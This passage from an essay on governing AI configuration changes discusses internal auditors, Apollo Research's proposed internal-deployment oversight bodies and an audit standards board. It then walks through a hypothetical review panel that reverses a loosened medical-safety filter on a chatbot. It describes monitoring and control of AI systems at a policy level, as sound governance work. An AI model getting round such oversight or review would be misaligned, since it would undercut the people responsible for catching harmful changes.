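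Internal auditors seem well suited to drawing random samples of configuration changes, because much of their job is already checking records. They could discover that teams regularly skip a required test even if nobody has complained. Schuett acknowledges that they add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that their usefulness is limited by how well they recognise bad practice. Auditors normally report on how well a system works and leave managers to fix it, so a company would still need someone else to rule on disputes.

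*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, proposes two bodies to oversee AI that a company uses internally: an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team. Together they would supervise decisions and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review. The report also proposes that companies specify who may use an advanced system and under what conditions.

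This would especially suit decisions about tool permissions and network access, since monitoring can detect a fault that no one has reported. The proposal covers only highly advanced systems used inside the company, so it would exclude a filter in a public chatbot. Stix and colleagues chose this narrow scope to avoid holding up other work, which is reasonable for a body that also has to watch the most dangerous systems.

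An audit standards board would be further from daily decisions. The best-known model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to set standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspect their work. A similar board for AI could specify what a configuration log must contain and how many records a reviewer must sample, then check whether reviewers at different companies followed these standards. The board would need to set rules about method, because a rule about one model's settings could be obsolete before the board finished consulting on it.

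A company could combine these designs without creating four large bureaucracies. Internal auditors could draw the random sample, a small panel could decide contested cases, and monitoring staff could carry out its orders. An outside standards board, if one existed, would check the auditors and the panel. The panel should not also run the monitoring, because it would then have to judge complaints about its own work.

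### A filter change from start to finish

Imagine a chatbot whose filter scores questions about medicines from 0 to 100 for danger and blocks any question that scores above 70. Nurses and carers complain that it refuses ordinary questions about doses, so the product team wants to raise the threshold to 80. The company has a three-person review panel with the following deadlines. (The case, the numbers and the deadlines are all hypothetical.)

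| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Team answers an objection from a colleague | 1 working day |
| Complaint reaches the panel | 30 days after the complainant could have known of the change |
| Chair grants or refuses permission | 2 working days after the complaint |
| Team hands over any missing records | 3 working days after permission |
| Panel rules | 7 working days after permission |
| Either side appeals to the directors' safety committee | 5 working days after the ruling |
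| Committee decides the appeal | 10 working days after the appeal |
| Emergency order expires | 72 hours, unless two panel members extend it |

The team's tests look good. At the new threshold, the filter blocks 3% of harmless questions instead of 6%, and misses 4% of dangerous ones instead of 2%. Under company rules, any loosening of a medical filter is high-risk, so the team logs both thresholds, the model version, the test results, its reasons and the command to undo the change. A safety engineer approves it. On Monday the team switches it on for 10% of users, and the company publishes a notice that it has relaxed the filter, without giving the number.

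Each month the company's auditors pick some changes from this class at random, and this one isn't among them. On Tuesday a customer support worker reads three conversations in which the chatbot told users who seemed distressed how much of a painkiller would be dangerous. She asks the team to reconsider the change. On Wednesday the team replies that three conversations out of many thousands prove little, and she complains to the panel.

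One panel member is always on call for emergencies. She may restore an earlier setting if she sees a credible risk of serious, irreversible harm, but she can't choose a new one. She resets the threshold to 70 that afternoon and gives written reasons within a day. The team loses little, since 90% of users never had the new threshold.

By Friday the chair has read the complaint and the team's one-page answer. The complaint is arguable because the log contains no test of conversations with distressed users, and such a test could have changed the decision. The chair grants permission for a full case, and two members extend the emergency order until the panel rules. If chairs let through one in four complaints, as English judges did in 2025, 40 complaints every three months would lead to about ten full cases. A body with time for 20 in that period could use the other half of its time to review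 changes drawn at random.

The team hands over its remaining records the following Wednesday. The panel includes one outsider and nobody who works with the team. It hears from the support worker, the team and a nurse who explains why the old filter was causing trouble in hospitals.

The panel rules on the Tuesday after that, 13 days after the complaint. In the Administrative Court, claimants whose 2025 cases had reached a final decision had waited 148 days on average. The panel accepts that the old filter was too strict, but finds that the team tested only single questions, when the danger often becomes clear over several messages. It cancels the change and, without choosing a threshold itself, tells the team to test conversations of several messages and then decide again.

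Either the team or the support worker could appeal, and the old threshold would stay in place during the appeal, but neither does. The team runs the test and finds that at a threshold of 80 the filter misses 9% of dangerous questions from people who seem distressed. It keeps 80 for ordinary conversations and sets a stricter threshold of 60 for those with signs of distress.

The panel publishes a one-page ruling that anyone who loosens a medical filter must test it on whole conversations, including some with distressed users. The rule expires after a year unless the panel renews it. The auditors add the test to their checklist so they can check whether it was run on changes nobody has complained about.

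The emergency power should also allow a filter to be loosened. Suppose the safety engineer had refused the change, and the team then discovered that the old filter was blocking parents who asked what to do after a child had swallowed tablets. Waiting two weeks for a ruling could be as dangerous as loosening the filter too far. The team could ask the member on call for a temporary exception, and she would have to answer within four hours. Any exception she granted would expire after 72 hours unless two members extended it, just as an order tightening the filter would.
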